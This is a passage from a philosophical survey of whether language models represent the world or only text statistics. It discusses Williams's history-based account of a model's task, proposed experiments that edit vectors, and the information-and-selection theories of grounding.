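Williams illustrates this with an imagined case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A language model that nobody has retrained still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

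He adopts Shea's view that a system's task depends on the history that gave it its behaviour, so that the choice between these tasks isn't arbitrary. Frogs evolved to snap at small, black, flying things because those things were usually food. A frog that catches a flying speck of dirt has therefore failed at its task, even though the speck was small and black.

A language model's history is its training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and its weights are adjusted according to how much probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text contains a mistake, this process rewards the model for predicting the mistake. Many models are then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. The developers may ask these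 people to prefer honest and helpful answers, so a model can come to produce an answer partly because it is true. Williams concludes that pre-training alone gives a model the task of producing probable text, and that human feedback can add the task of getting facts right.

A model's task doesn't determine what the model represents while doing it. When a model with only pre-training continues a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might first work out a country's real capital and then change it to the answer that writer would give. And a model trained with human feedback might answer factual questions correctly by relying on patterns in text.

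*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) disputes that feedback directs a model towards the world. It argues that a model that has only been pre-trained represents how words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts its representations towards what people believe. The story about Kraków supports this argument. Raters who hadn't heard the news would reward "Warsaw", so the reward depends on their beliefs even when those are false.

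Williams's view could be defended by pointing out that the raters' beliefs about capitals are mostly true because they learned them from the facts, so the facts also help to explain why training rewarded those answers. The frog raises a similar question, because the history of its snapping involves black specks, flies and food. Theories that base content on history have to say which part of the history determines the content. Feedback from people makes that history longer, but it isn't clear that it raises a new problem. The defence is weakest for subjects on which the raters are often wrong.

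### Tightening one match at a time

Williams proposes an experiment to find out whether a model exploits the match between its vectors and the world or the match between its vectors and text statistics. Researchers would rearrange the vectors in some layer to match the world more closely, and measure how much the model improves. Separately, they would do the same for text statistics. The change that helps more would suggest which match the model relies on. Loosening each match should have the opposite effect.

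The test works only where relationships in the world differ from how often things appear together in text. For example, people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Similarly, London is about 150 kilometres from Calais and 5,570 from New York, but London and New York appear together in a lot of English text. An arrangement based on the world would put London near Calais, while one based on such text would put it near New York. The researchers could move the vectors by the same amount towards each arrangement and compare the results.

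They would also have to measure success according to how the model was trained. A model with only pre-training improves when it gives more probability to what people actually write, including their mistakes, while a model trained with human feedback improves when it gives true answers more often. The same change could therefore count as an improvement in one model but not in another.

Williams considers the study by Chen and colleagues a step towards this experiment, since moving vectors towards or away from the true coordinates strengthens or weakens their match with the world. But GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2 were trained without human feedback, so on his view the researchers should have checked whether the models gave the most probable answer rather than the right country. They also changed only the match with the world, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether that match or the match with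 the text mattered.

The design is also limited because each test used one city's edited vector to find that same city's country. Pushing the vector far from its usual position would worsen the model's answers even if the model used positions only as labels, since it might no longer recognise the city. To show that the model uses relations between cities, researchers would have to change those relations while keeping each city recognisable, as in Artiga's test.

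The study would fare better under Jacqueline Harding's account of representation. She also requires that a system use an internal state, and she would test this by changing the state and checking whether performance gets worse. But as Williams reports, she lets researchers stipulate the task, so on her approach Chen and colleagues were free to choose "name the right country". Williams wants the task to be a fact about the system that doesn't depend on an interpreter, a disagreement that affects how to score such an experiment more than how to run it.

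The proposed experiment would also be hard to interpret because the structure of text statistics depends on how they are counted. In the colour study, counting neighbours within one, two or three words gave three different results. If tightening the match with one set of counts doesn't help, the model may rely on another. As with Artiga's test, the later layers might also need retraining before the comparison is fair. It would be good evidence that the model represents the world if matching the world more closely clearly helped more than matching any of several plausible text statistics, but failing to find such a difference would leave the question open.

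The version that *Mind & Language* published in 2026 keeps the cautious conclusion that text-based models might represent the real world, but that to show this, researchers must rule out more deflationary interpretations, such as the one about text statistics.

### Information and selection

Something other than a match in structure could also connect a model to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has a suitable history of selection. The information may arrive through a long, indirect chain. For example, a coconut affects what someone writes, the writing affects the model's training, and the training affects its vectors.

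*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) makes a similar point about the chain. People also know many things only through other people's words, and they can still talk about those things. The harder problem is whether a model's states have a function directed at things in the world rather than at text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model can acquire such a function in two ways. Fine-tuning on human preferences can provide it directly, for much the same reasons that Williams gives. They think pre-training alone can also provide it in limited domains, if it selects for internal states because they track something in the world. On their account, having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. They add that having states with content in this sense doesn't mean a system understands language or is conscious.

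In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) rejects the way this debate frames the problem. He argues that grounding, if it is real, is not a relation within language, yet any theory of grounding only adds another description linked to other descriptions. In his view, talk of representation makes this worse because it treats an organism's encounter with the world, which comes before language, as content whose accuracy we assess in language.

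He is right that a theory of grounding isn't itself grounding, but it can still be correct, just as a theory of digestion can be correct without digesting anything. The objection needs a further reason to think that the encounter with the world has features no description can capture. It is also weaker against exploited correspondence than against purely verbal definitions, because researchers could disprove a claim of exploitation by changing a model's vectors and measuring its performance.

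### Content without a map

Under the account based on information and selection, a model can represent the world without a map, and its representations can form an organised family without one too. Suppose a city's position along one direction in a model increases by a tenth of a unit per degree of latitude north. Madrid, at about 40 degrees, has position 4.0, and Oslo, at about 60 degrees, has position 6.0. Later layers use a city's position to predict whether a story set there in January will mention snow. If training kept this arrangement because the positions correlate with latitude, each position can represent a latitude. The positions form an organised family because the same rule relates position to latitude for every city.

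The gap between Madrid and Oslo is 2.0, which corresponds to 20 degrees. A table of such gaps would closely match the structure of the world, because the match follows automatically from the rule for single positions. In this example, no part of the model compares the two cities, so the gap represents nothing, like the difference between two bee dances that no bee compares. Measuring distances between vectors, as Abdou and colleagues did, therefore can't distinguish a map from an organised family whose members each get their content separately.

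Williams doubts that correlation can explain what a language model's vectors represent, because words often occur when the things they refer to are absent. People write about coconuts with none nearby, which is a problem for the claim that a vector signals the presence of a coconut. It is less of a problem for latitude, because a position on the model's map only has to correlate with the latitude of the place named in the text, which is the same wherever the writer is.

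The rival explanation applies here too, because the position may correlate with wintry words as well as with latitude. Venice is further north than Vladivostok, for example, but writers probably associate Vladivostok more with snow. Venice should therefore be further along the direction if it tracks latitude, and Vladivostok should be further along if it tracks wintry words. Comparing many such pairs would show which property the positions follow more closely, and changing the positions would show which property the model's predictions depend on.

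To find a map, researchers would need a task that involves more than one place at once, such as deciding whether Oslo or Rome is closer to Madrid, and a component that compares the places' vectors, as the boundary heads compare a count and a width. If changing the distances between the vectors changed the model's answers to match, the relation between the vectors would represent a relation between the places. The three studies probed or edited one name at a time, so they did not test this.
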